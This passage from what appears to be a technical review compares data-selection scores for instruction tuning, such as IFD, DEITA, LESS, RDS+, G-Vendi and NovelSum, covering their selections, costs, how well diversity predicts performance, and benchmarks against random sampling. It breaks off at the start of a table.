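| NUGGETS | One pair | The model and an anchor set | Yes | Good demonstrations for the anchor tasks |
| LESS | One pair against a query set | Gradients from a briefly trained model | Yes | Examples that change the weights as the queries would |
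| RDS+ | One example against a query set | The last layer of a language model | Slightly | Texts that resemble the queries |

IFD and RDS+ depend less on the model used to compute them than you would expect from their definitions. Li and colleagues found that perplexity differs in scale from model to model while IFD stays in a similar range, which is part of why GPT-2 can stand in for a larger model. Ivison's group used eight different models to select data with RDS+, then trained eight models on each selection. The average result ranged only from 60.5 to 63.0 across the selecting models, and it was 61.9 when a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters selected the data.

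### What ends up in the selected sets

The scores pick different examples when a pool mixes several sources. Ivison and colleagues built a pool of 5.8 million examples from the data sources used for Tülu 2, an open family of instruction-tuned models. Open Orca, a collection of answers written by GPT models, makes up 71% of the pool. Another 23% comes from FLAN, which turns academic language tasks into instructions, often with very short answers. ShareGPT, which contains users' conversations with ChatGPT, makes up less than 2%.

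IFD selected far more ShareGPT data than a random sample contains, and top perplexity selected far more FLAN data. One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but the chart's caption and the test results support this reading. When each score chose 10,000 examples from a 200,000-example sample of the pool, the model trained on the IFD selection had an AlpacaEval win rate of 45.9%, against 4.3% for top perplexity. On SQuAD, a reading test that compares the model's answer word by word with a short reference answer, the IFD model scored 57.9 and the top-perplexity model 77.6. With 326,000 examples, the IFD model's SQuAD score fell to 17.0. These results would make sense if ShareGPT's conversations with ChatGPT teach a model to give long answers and FLAN teaches it to give terse ones.

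The split follows from the formulas. Like "Frustration" in the earlier tweet example, a one-word FLAN answer has a high perplexity but a low IFD. A long ChatGPT reply to a short request has a low perplexity but a high IFD.

Researchers also disagree about what a high IFD means. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT rate 100 instructions from the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD and 100 from the bottom 5%. The high-IFD instructions scored higher on scope, complexity, depth and required knowledge, but lower on clarity and simplicity. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that IFD finds demanding instructions. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) interprets a high IFD as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful, which also fits the lower clarity ratings.

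DEITA's selections can score poorly even on DEITA's own measure. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods' selections of 50,000 examples from Tulu 3 by their average score from DEITA's quality scorer and by the effective rank of their embeddings. Like the Vendi score, effective rank estimates how many directions a set is spread over.

| Selected by | Average DEITA quality score | Effective rank |
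|---|---|---|
| H-MSAE | 4.993 | 158.15 |
| MIG | 4.598 | 149.13 |
| InsTag | 4.049 | 154.10 |
| Random sample | 3.848 | 156.07 |
| DEITA | 3.776 | 150.12 |

DEITA's selection had lower average quality and less variety than a random sample. InsTag's selection, which doesn't use the quality scorer, did better on both measures. MIG, the method of Chen and colleagues, favors high-scoring examples whose tags are still rare in the set. H-MSAE does something similar with features learned from embeddings. Its high average quality is expected because it uses the quality scorer to choose examples.

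Cui and colleagues do not explain DEITA's result, but there are two plausible causes. One is the complexity score, which adds up over the turns of a conversation. A single-turn example has a maximum product of 6 × 6 = 36. An eight-turn conversation with an easy complexity of 2 per turn and a mediocre quality of 3 has a product of 8 × 2 × 3 = 48, so it outranks every single-turn example. Chen's group also suspect that DEITA's scores and tag counts favour long conversations over maths and code examples, which usually have one turn. The other plausible cause is the quality score, which Cui's group report is higher for shorter examples. If so, conversations with high complexity scores will tend to have low quality scores.

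That preference seems to contradict the finding in *Safactory* that the quality scorer favours long responses. The data pools may explain the difference. *Safactory* tested the scorer on Alpaca, whose short, single-turn examples resemble the scorer's training data. Long conversations are unlike anything in that training data.

The other possible cause is Repr Filter. If it skips many candidates as too similar, DEITA has to go far down its ranking to fill the budget, and the ranking then has little effect on which examples it selects. When Chen and colleagues ran DEITA on the million-example OpenHermes pool, a threshold of 0.9 left fewer than the 50,000 examples they wanted, so they raised it to 0.95. This also supports the earlier reading of the rule, because a higher threshold admits more examples only if it limits similarity, not distance.

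The evidence is mixed on whether DEITA's filter, which admits only distinctive examples, lowered its average quality. MIG uses both of DEITA's scorers without such a filter, and its average quality was much higher, which suggests that the filter is the cause. But the filter should also raise the effective rank, and DEITA's was below that of a random sample. Too many similar conversations would explain that better. Comparing the number of turns and the average complexity of the selected examples would help separate the two causes.

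### How much the selections overlap

Few papers measure how many examples two scores select in common. *SPICE* (2026) introduces a method that weighs the information an example adds against its conflict with other examples. It compares the 10% of a pool that this method selects with other methods' selections, using Jaccard overlap, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two independent random samples of 10% share about 1% of the pool and together cover about 19%, so their overlap is about 0.05.

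A random sample overlapped with the SPICE selection by 0.05, compared with 0.08 for SelectIT, 0.02 for IFD and 0.01 for LESS. By chance alone, 10 in every 100 selected examples would also be in the SPICE selection, but the rate was about 4 in 100 for IFD and 2 in 100 for LESS. IFD and LESS therefore gave low ranks to many of the examples that SPICE preferred. The figures do not show how much IFD, SelectIT and LESS overlap with one another.

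Nayak and colleagues compared the scores that use a query set. RDS+ selections had more in common with those of an ordinary embedding model than with those of LESS. LESS tended to select shorter examples, and RDS+ tended to select longer ones.

### What selection costs

Diddee and Ippolito estimated how long IFD and DEITA would take to select data from four pools on a rented machine with eight GPUs, and compared this with the time needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on each whole pool.

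| Pool | Examples | IFD selection (minutes) | DEITA selection (minutes) | Training on everything (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol | 196,000 | 3,290 | 1,000 | 1,620 |
| FLAN | 88,000 | 1,448 | 440 | 220 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 855 | 260 | 120 |
| Dolly | 15,000 | 247 | 75 | 40 |

IFD selection took longer than full training on all four pools. DEITA saved time only on Evol, and training on the selected examples takes more time. AlpaGasus was cheaper than full training on every pool. On Evol, its ChatGPT fees were about $50, compared with $216 for full training.

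These times are partly extrapolated: Diddee and Ippolito worked out a rate per 1,000 examples, 16.45 minutes for IFD and 5 for DEITA, and multiplied it by the size of the pool (rounded to 200,000 for Evol). The rates depend heavily on software. DEITA's scoring step took 2 minutes per 1,000 examples with vLLM, a program that runs language models efficiently, and 120 minutes without it, which would have made DEITA far slower than IFD.

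Other studies measured very different run times. In the T-SHIRT tests, where GPT-2 computed the IFD scores, IFD was much faster than DEITA, reversing the order. Cui and colleagues timed DEITA on the 939,000 examples of Tulu 3 with a single newer GPU. It took 11 hours and 38 minutes, or about 0.7 minutes per 1,000 examples. InsTag took 28 hours and 28 minutes, nearly all of it spent writing tags. Whether selection takes longer than training therefore depends on the implementation and the hardware, so a result from one study can't be assumed to hold in another.

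The computation needed for selection depends more on the size of the pool than on the number of examples selected, because most scores have to process every candidate. Ivison and colleagues estimate that training on a text takes three times as many operations per token as reading it. By their formulas, selecting 10,000 examples from 5.8 million with RDS+ takes about 190 times as much computation as training on them for two epochs. LESS would take about 870 times as much, since it computes gradients for the whole pool at three checkpoints. They did not run LESS at that scale. If 326,000 examples are selected instead, the ratio for RDS+ falls to about 6. Their measured times agree with the estimate. Processing a pool of 4.8 million examples for RDS+ took 87 GPU-hours, while training on 10,000 examples took about half an hour on one GPU.

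## Do diversity scores predict how well the trained model does?

Choosing training data by a diversity score makes sense only if the score rises as a set becomes more varied and if more varied sets train better models. Researchers have tested these assumptions separately, and a score can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Do the scores track diversity?

Su and colleagues tested the first assumption with EmbDivBench, a benchmark that involves no model training. They built datasets whose diversity they controlled, then checked whether each of 21 measures ranked the datasets correctly. They varied three things, one at a time:

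- **Variety** is the number of categories, from 10 to 50.
- **Balance** is how evenly the items spread over 50 categories. At one extreme all categories have the same size. At the other, one category holds half of the items and the next four hold another 30%.
- **Disparity** is how much the categories differ. The 50 categories fall into 10 to 50 broader groups. With 10 groups, every category has four close relatives, and with 50 groups it has none.

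Each test has five datasets of 10,000 items that differ in only one of these respects. One version uses simulated embeddings, scattered around a centre for each category. The other uses sentences from English Wikipedia, with topics as the categories. The benchmark reports Spearman's rank correlation between the datasets' true order and the order a measure gives. Swapping one pair of neighbouring datasets lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and swapping two separate pairs lowers it to 0.8.

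The table shows the best measure from each of the four families that Su's group distinguish, with its average correlation on the Wikipedia text.

| Measure | What it computes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | How equal the distances from each item to all the others are | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | How far items lie from the centre of their cluster | 0.85 |
| Chamfer Distance | The average distance from an item to its nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
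| Vendi score | The effective number of distinct items | 0.77 |

The Vendi score therefore makes the equivalent of slightly more than two swaps per test, and Graph Entropy slightly more than one. Mean pairwise distance, the most common measure in the literature, did worse than both. Its average correlation on text was about half its average on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

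A simple case suggests why. If a set has k equally large groups of identical texts, and the groups have nothing in common, the mean pairwise distance is close to 1 − 1/k. Going from 10 groups to 50 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.98, while the Vendi score rises from 10 to 50. Noise in real text can easily hide such a small change in distance.

Nearly every measure did worse on real text than on simulated data. Six measures, including the Vendi score, had a correlation of at least 0.9 on all three tests with simulated data, but none did with Wikipedia sentences. The log-determinant, which determinantal point processes use, ordered the simulated disparity datasets perfectly but had a correlation of only 0.24 on the text version. Wrong labels may explain some of the drop. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences by hand and found that about 18% were not about their category's topic.

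Graph Entropy has a weakness that the benchmark does not test. For each item, it divides the distances to all other items by their sum, so only their relative sizes matter. Three texts at a distance of 0.1 from one another get the same Graph Entropy as three texts at a distance of 1, because the distances within each set are equal. The Vendi score is 1.34 for the first set and 3 for the second. A collection of evenly spaced paraphrases could therefore get a very high Graph Entropy.

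The embedding model also affects the results. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with the main embedding model, reasonable on both with a second, and strong only on balance with a third. With a model that embeds writing style, the measures could not detect differences in topic. The benchmark uses single sentences, while an instruction and its response can run to several pages.

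Some researchers validate a diversity measure by showing that it correlates with trained models' performance. Su and colleagues object that such a measure could be measuring something other than diversity that also helps training. The studies below therefore test only whether a score predicts performance, not whether it measures diversity.

### G-Vendi: the diversity of gradients

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, proposed G-Vendi, which applies the Vendi formula to loss gradients instead of text embeddings. The reasoning is the same as in LESS, which selects examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. If the target task is unknown, a set whose gradients point in many directions is more likely to contain examples useful for it.

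The calculation has three steps:

1. Run each example through a small, ready-made model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and compute the gradient of the loss on the response. This gradient has about half a billion entries.
2. Scale the gradient to length 1 and compress it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
3. Compute the Vendi score of the compressed gradients.

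The model needs no warm-up training, which LESS does need. Since the vectors have 1,024 entries, G-Vendi cannot exceed 1,024.

Gradients may group examples differently from embeddings. A problem about sharing apples among children and one about splitting a restaurant bill use different words, so their embeddings differ. But both need the same division, so their gradients should be more alike.

To test whether G-Vendi predicts performance, Jung and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model write 1.5 million maths problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Using a single generator for each task kept the examples similar in quality. They drew 300 training sets from these pools, with 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples in each maths set and 10,000 or 50,000 in each NLI set.

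Random sampling alone would have given sets with nearly equal diversity. The researchers therefore also made more diverse sets by sampling evenly across clusters, and less diverse ones by starting from a few examples and repeatedly adding others similar to them. Mixing these sets filled the range between them. The researchers used both gradients and embeddings to build the sets so that they would also differ on the rival measures.

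They then trained a model on each set and tested it on seven benchmarks for its task that differed from the data used to build the pool. For each benchmark, they divided the model's accuracy by that of a reference model trained on the whole pool, then averaged the seven ratios. A gain of 3 percentage points therefore counts six times as much where the reference model scores 15% as where it scores 90%.

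The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and this average. The maths figures are for sets of 100,000 examples.

| Measure | Maths | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Entropy of the reasoning skills involved | 0.81 | – |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean pairwise distance of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of two-token sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |

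G-Vendi predicted performance best on both tasks, even though the embedding model was about 14 times as large as the model that supplied the gradients. In maths, the ordinary Vendi score did no better than mean pairwise distance, which did poorly in EmbDivBench. Average perplexity correlated with performance in opposite directions on the two tasks, so choosing surprising data would have helped in one and hurt in the other.

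Some sets of 10,000 examples trained better models than less diverse sets of 100,000. This happened less often on the test questions of GSM8K and MATH, the two datasets the maths pool was modelled on, where the size of the set mattered more. At 100,000 examples, a G-Vendi below about 40 hurt performance, but raising it above that level did not consistently help.

The choice of the small model made a moderate difference. In maths, with sets of 10,000 examples, the correlation was 0.90 with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, 0.91 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 0.77 with a Qwen model without instruction tuning. The Llama model may do slightly better because it comes from the same base model as the one being trained.

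### Two datasets that the scores rank in opposite ways

The correlations show that G-Vendi and the embedding-based score differ, but they don't show what each responds to. To find out, Jung and colleagues built two maths datasets of 100,000 problems each. They gave the generator seed problems as examples, along with a persona, a short description of a person to write for. DiverseReason used 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, so it has many kinds of reasoning in few settings. DiversePersona used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas, so it has few kinds of reasoning in many settings.

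They drew samples of two sizes from each dataset and trained models on them. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Sample | Dataset | Performance on unseen benchmarks | G-Vendi | Vendi score on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | DiverseReason | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| 10,000 | DiversePersona | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |
| 50,000 | DiverseReason | 63.5 | 103.6 | 30.8 |
| 50,000 | DiversePersona | 42.1 | 88 | 31.2 |

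The embedding-based score ranks DiversePersona above DiverseReason, while G-Vendi ranks DiverseReason higher, which matches the trained models' performance. The gap in the embedding-based score is clear at 10,000 examples. At 50,000 it is 0.4, less than the standard deviation between runs, so the score barely separates two datasets that differ by more than 20 points in performance.

Like the ordinary Vendi score, G-Vendi grows with the size of the set: DiverseReason's rises from 63 to 104 between the two samples.

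### NovelSum

The G-Vendi study used synthetic data for two reasoning tasks. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, ran a similar test on general instruction data and proposed their own measure, NovelSum. It adds up the "novelty" of every example in a set:

novelty of x = sum over the other examples y of (1 / rank of y) · density(y) · distance(x, y)

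The nearest neighbour of x has rank 1, the second nearest has rank 2, and so on, so close neighbours count most. Suppose that x has three neighbours, at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Ignoring density, its novelty is 0.1 + 0.5/2 + 0.8/3 = 0.62. If the nearest neighbour becomes an exact copy of x, the novelty falls 16% to 0.52, while a plain sum of distances would fall by only 7%, from 1.4 to 1.3.

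Maths and code examples lie close together in embedding space, but two that look alike can still teach a model different things. To make up for this, the density factor is larger for examples from crowded parts of the pool, which increases the distances between them.

Yang and colleagues made 53 sets of 10,000 examples from WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat, plus a few from other sources. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on these sets and Qwen2.5-7B on 25 sets. They measured performance as the sum of the standardised scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Each figure in the table is the average of the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation.

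| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Evenness over clusters of the pool | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Cluster Inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Vendi score (order 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Closeness of the pool to the selected set | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Sum of pairwise cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Share of distinct words in each text | −0.27 | −0.30 |

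NovelSum correlates best with both models' performance, and every other measure except the last correlates less well with Qwen's performance than with LLaMA's. But NovelSum's correlation depends heavily on its settings. Doubling the exponent on the density factor lowers the LLaMA correlation from 0.97 to 0.76, and doubling the exponent on the rank weights lowers it to 0.81. Yang and colleagues compared these settings on the same LLaMA sets, so the 0.97 may partly reflect a good fit to those sets, and the 0.90 on Qwen is the safer figure.

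The training sets also make high correlations easy to get. In 24 of the LLaMA runs and 10 of the Qwen runs, the training set was a smaller number of examples, each repeated many times. The most extreme LLaMA set was one example repeated 10,000 times. Almost any measure that detects copying will give these sets low scores, and the models trained on the most repetitive ones did very badly.

Someone choosing data needs to compare sensible sets from the same pool. The table shows the five methods of selecting from the main pool that have complete figures in the paper's main comparison. K-means takes equal numbers from each cluster, K-Center-Greedy repeatedly adds the example farthest from those already selected, and QDIT repeatedly adds the example that brings the set closest to the rest of the pool.

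| Selection | Performance, LLaMA | NovelSum | Vendi score | Performance, Qwen | NovelSum | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1.32 | 0.693 | 1,700 | 1.06 | 0.440 | 160 |
| K-Center-Greedy | 1.31 | 0.687 | 2,530 | 1.45 | 0.505 | 309 |
| QDIT | 1.25 | 0.673 | 1,590 | 1.23 | 0.403 | 260 |
| Random sample | 1.20 | 0.675 | 1,610 | 0.87 | 0.408 | 141 |
| Repr Filter | 1.05 | 0.671 | 2,230 | 1.35 | 0.495 | 715 |

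(The paper's Vendi scores are 10,000 times as large as those in the table. It gives 10,800 for the single repeated example, whose score should be 1, so the calculation apparently omits the division by the number of items. This does not change the ranking of sets of equal size.)

Across these five sets, NovelSum's rank correlation with performance is 0.9 on LLaMA and 0.7 on Qwen, while the Vendi score's is 0.1 on LLaMA and 0.9 on Qwen. Five sets are too few to show which measure is better. But although the Vendi score has an overall correlation of 0.78 on LLaMA, it did not help to choose among these methods there. Repr Filter had the second-highest Vendi score and produced the worst of the five models.

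Yang and colleagues also selected data directly with NovelSum. Their method, NovelSelect, starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds the example with the highest novelty. On LLaMA, the resulting model scored 6.47 on MT-Bench and won 78.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 6.18 and 75.5% for random selection. The next-best method, K-means, scored 6.33 and 75.5%. These are averages of three runs, reported without a measure of spread, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, NovelSelect's set had a NovelSum of 0.762, well above any set in the table, and its model scored highest. The set's Vendi score was 2,550, almost the same as that of the K-Center-Greedy set, whose model did worse.

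Computing the embeddings took just under two hours, and selecting 10,000 examples from the pool of 396,000 then took about an hour on eight GPUs. Training on the whole pool would have taken about 40 hours.

### Diversity in instructions and in responses

A dataset can have varied instructions but monotonous responses, or the reverse. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025; not the IFD researchers) varied the diversity of each separately. They collected 117,000 instructions from open datasets and had one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write all the responses to keep their quality similar.

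They controlled diversity at three levels. The broadest is the number of topics, found by clustering embeddings. The middle level is the number of tags, as in InsTag. The finest is the number of different tokens that occur between 10 and 500 times, which excludes common words and punctuation as well as names and typing errors. For each level they built a series of sets, typically seven, from the lowest diversity the method could reach to the highest.

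They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set and had a judge compare each model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means the two models are equally good. The table shows how many points the fitted line rises between the lowest and highest diversity.

| What varies | Instructions, 10,000 examples | Instructions, 30,000 examples | Responses, 10,000 examples | Responses, 30,000 examples |
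|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 2.37 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Tags | 4.93 | 2.07 | 3.61 | 2.00 |
| Tokens | −5.45 | −1.80 | 5.35 | 10.06 |

More topics and more tags helped in both instructions and responses, though the effect of topics was small. Token diversity helped in responses and hurt in instructions. The researchers point out that training teaches the model to predict the response, so more varied responses directly add variety to what it learns. They suggest that instructions may need recurring wording for the model to learn what a request looks like. They did not test this explanation.

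Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron judged these comparisons and had also written the training responses, so it could have favoured answers in its own style. Scores also rose with the token diversity of the responses when GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct were the judges.

Length is another concern, because longer responses usually contain more different tokens. Across all the sets of 10,000 examples, average response length had a correlation of 0.73 with performance, compared with 0.58 for the best diversity measure, the entropy of the response tokens. The best predictor was therefore not a measure of diversity, which is the problem Su and colleagues warn about. But when the researchers kept responses at about 500 tokens in every set, performance still rose with token diversity, so length does not explain the whole effect.

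The clear relationship also disappeared when the researchers counted words instead of the model's own tokens. That is surprising if a varied vocabulary is what helps, and it makes the token result less certain.

In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) varied only the responses. They had Llama 3.2 3B write up to 64 correct solutions to each of about 7,100 GSM8K questions, using a different problem-solving strategy for each solution, such as working backwards. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. They measured the share of problems on which at least one of 64 attempts was right, averaged over six maths benchmarks.

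Reinforcement learning alone reached 44.2%. Fine-tuning first on 16 solutions per question raised this to 48.1%, while using 64 solutions gave 47.6%, so more variety helped only up to a point. The researchers suspect that 16 worked best because the reinforcement learning also compared 16 attempts at a time, so each group could include most of the strategies.

In one comparison, a higher Vendi score went with better performance. Sixteen solutions per question from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, had a score of 10.95, against 13.81 for solutions written by the model being trained. Training on QwQ-32B's solutions led to a worse result with 64 attempts. But the two sets also came from different models, and the model trained on QwQ-32B's solutions was wordier and more repetitive.

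When RRV and colleagues also trained on varied solutions with wrong final answers, adding more strategies lowered performance. These models did worse on all six benchmarks than models trained with reinforcement learning alone.

### From correlation to selection

If two sets resemble those in the study and have the same size and generator, the one with the higher G-Vendi will probably train a model that does better on unfamiliar maths problems. This correlation may not hold when the score is used to select data, because selection looks for sets that score higher than those a researcher would normally sample.

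*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.973 between its diversity measure and accuracy on GSM8K, but from only seven synthetic datasets, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to above 0.99. A model generated each dataset from seed data, and the planned difference between the datasets was the share of GSM8K examples in that seed data. Any other property that changes steadily with that share would also correlate with accuracy.

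The correlations also depend on how widely the sets range in diversity. Jung's group deliberately made sets of similar examples, because random samples all had about the same diversity. Their correlations therefore partly reflect how badly models do after training on repetitive data. Someone choosing between a random sample and a selected one is working at the upper end of the diversity range, where the maths results on familiar test questions had already levelled off.

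Selecting data also changes its quality, which these studies held as constant as they could. Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi cannot be used to compare arbitrary datasets from different sources, because it correlated with performance only when they controlled quality carefully. In a mixed pool, a garbled response could have an unusual gradient and raise the score. The experiment with wrong solutions shows that variety among bad examples can do harm.

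Jung and colleagues tried to raise gradient diversity deliberately by generating new data. Their method, Prismatic Synthesis, groups the existing examples by gradient, has a model write new ones, and keeps only those that fall into the smaller groups. With ordinary generation, performance stopped improving between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, even when the personas were varied. With Prismatic Synthesis, it kept improving beyond 100,000. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a million of these examples averaged 75.3 on seven hard maths benchmarks, against 72.8 for a model of the same size that had learned from a teacher 20 times as large. This is good evidence that gradient diversity is useful when one can write new examples. In a fixed pool, where no examples can be added, selecting for diversity may soon pick odd or faulty ones.

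*A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) compared diverse and random selection from a fixed pool, but for pretraining a French language model rather than instruction tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model afterwards, the two kinds of data gave similar results. When they trained only the output layer, diverse data did better at small sizes, but its advantage shrank as the selected sets grew and disappeared at about a sixth of the full data. The researchers think the smaller sets did better because the sampler could be more selective.

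## Do these scores beat a random sample?

Researchers who propose a selection score usually choose the pool, the budget and the tests themselves. Three groups have instead run existing scores in one set-up and compared each with random samples of the same size. All three tested IFD, and one tested DEITA. None tested the Vendi score, so the correlation studies above remain the main evidence on it.

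### Four pools and three budgets

Diddee and Ippolito selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from each of four pools and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on them. The pools were Alpaca, Dolly, FLAN and Evol, a set of instructions rewritten by ChatGPT. They compared IFD, DEITA, AlpaGasus and choosing the longest responses with random selection, which they ran with three seeds. The comparison covered more than 60 combinations.

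Diddee and Ippolito compared each model trained on selected data with one trained on a random sample of the same size from the same pool, rather than with the usual model trained on the whole pool. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to 300 of the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, with the correction for length. A win rate of 50% means that selection did no better than random sampling. With 300 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of up to about three percentage points, so a small lead could easily be luck.

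DEITA was the only strategy that consistently beat random selection on this test. Its lead shrank by nearly 15% when the budget grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples, and Diddee and Ippolito suspect that it could vanish at some larger budget. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because every selection approaches the whole pool as the budget grows. They also changed DEITA's default similarity threshold, which had left some selections short of examples.

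IFD was the best strategy on Dolly with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Diddee and Ippolito use this to warn that a strategy chosen by testing at a small budget may be the wrong one for a larger budget. But Dolly has only 15,000 examples, so any two selections of 10,000 share at least half of their examples, and chance could have changed the ranking of the models trained on them.

Other tests ranked the strategies differently. On MMLU, random selection came last by a clear margin, and the other strategies were hard to tell apart. At a budget of 1,000, the twelve printed scores for models trained on selected data were all between 34.3 and 35.4. Random selection was competitive on the average of seven tasks, especially at larger budgets. It was also competitive on IFEval, even though the random figure there includes the weaker "strict random" models, which were trained only on examples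 that no strategy had picked.

At the smallest budget, DEITA did well on both AlpacaEval and IFEval. At larger budgets, results on the two tests conflicted, so there was no clear winner. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise which response faithfully follows an instruction, models trained on the whole pool consistently beat those trained on selected or random subsets.

The strict random models did worse than all the others in most of the tests. This suggests that the strategies picked some useful examples, even if ordinary random samples contained enough of them to compete. But one of the strategies picks the longest responses, so removing its choices leaves no very long ones. The strict random models could have done badly for that reason alone, whether or not the other strategies picked useful examples.

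Diddee and Ippolito also looked for a faster way to find the best selection strategy for a given pool. They repeated the experiments with LoRA, which took half as long. The LoRA models' IFEval scores did not correlate with those of the fully fine-tuned models, so they could not be used to predict the best strategy.

### Five random samples from two larger pools

The largest pool in that study had 196,000 examples. Xia and colleagues used two larger pools, OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat, which has about 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They selected 10,000 examples from each pool and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B on them.

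They left out DEITA and other methods that rely on a stronger model, saying that scoring such large pools would cost too much. That reason is weaker for DEITA, which Cui's group later ran on 939,000 examples in under 12 hours.

Two of the six methods tested aim at diversity. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples whose embeddings lie farthest from those already selected. ZIP selects sets that a compression program cannot shrink much, a sign of little repetition. The table gives the average of six measures: BBH, GSM8K, MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, and the strict and loose versions of IFEval, so IFEval makes up a third of the average.

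| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random samples, range | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| Five random samples, average | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
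| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

IFD-selected data scored below all five random samples in three of the four settings and within their range in the fourth. In those three settings, it scored 3.5 to 4.7 standard deviations below the random average, which is too far to be due to chance.

If a selection method were equivalent to random sampling, it would beat all five random samples one time in six and lose to all five one time in six. Over 24 comparisons, that would give about four wins and four losses. The methods actually had five wins and ten losses, so as a group they won about as often as expected by chance but lost more often than expected. All five wins came from methods that aim at diversity or favour long responses, and no method won in all four settings.

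Much of IFD's shortfall against random samples comes from single tests. With Qwen2-7B on OpenHermes, IFD scored 56.7 on MMLU, while the random samples scored about 68. That test accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap in average score. IFD had the best HumanEval score of any method in that setting, 68.5, but with Llama 3 on the same pool it had the worst, 32.4.

LESS was at a disadvantage in this study because Xia's group wanted a general-purpose model and so used 1,000 random examples from the pool as its query set. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well it works for a specific task.

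IFD still did not beat random selection with a larger sample of 50,000 WildChat examples for Qwen2-7B. It scored 59.1, the same as the lowest of five random samples, and the highest scored 60.3. ZIP (61.3) and DiverseEvol (60.5) again beat all five. The corresponding Llama 3 results for IFD, LESS and SelectIT are unusable because they repeat the figures for 10,000 examples digit for digit.

### A significance test with little power

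Xia's group also tested whether any method was significantly better than random selection. None was, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92, above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the test they chose could hardly have produced a significant result.

They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two groups of numbers by taking every pair with one number from each group and counting how often the number from the first group is higher. Here the first group was a method's scores on the different benchmarks, and the second was the random models' scores on the same benchmarks. Some pairs therefore compare a method's IFEval score with a random model's GSM8K score, and we learn nothing about the method from those pairs.

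With Qwen2-7B on OpenHermes, the random models averaged 82.6 on GSM8K, 68.2 on MMLU, 62.2 on HumanEval, 61.1 on BBH, and 38.4 and 36.1 on the two versions of IFEval. If a method scored exactly three points higher on every test, a larger gain than any in the table, the p-value would be about 0.2. Its GSM8K score would still be higher than every score on the other tests, and its IFEval scores would still be lower than nearly all of them, so most pairs of scores would stay in the same order. Even a ten-point gain on every test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

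Scores differ far more between benchmarks than between methods. A useful test would compare scores on the same benchmark, or compare a method's average with the spread of the averages from random samples, as above. The researchers also tested only whether a method is better than random, so their test could not show that IFD was worse.

### When the pool grows from 200,000 to 5.8 million

A useful score should select better data from a larger pool, because there are more examples to choose from. Ivison and colleagues tested this by selecting 10,000 examples from their full pool of 5.8 million (one in 580) and 10,000 from a random subset of 200,000 (one in 20). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection and ran seven tests.

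The study used two random baselines. One samples uniformly at random from the whole pool, which is mostly Open Orca. The other, called balanced, draws equal numbers from each source as far as the supply allows. Results for both baselines are averaged over three runs with a fresh sample each time, whereas the other methods had one run each. The study did not include DEITA.

| Test | Balanced random, 200,000 | IFD, 200,000 | RDS+, 200,000 | Balanced random, 5.8 million | IFD, 5.8 million | RDS+, 5.8 million |
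|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
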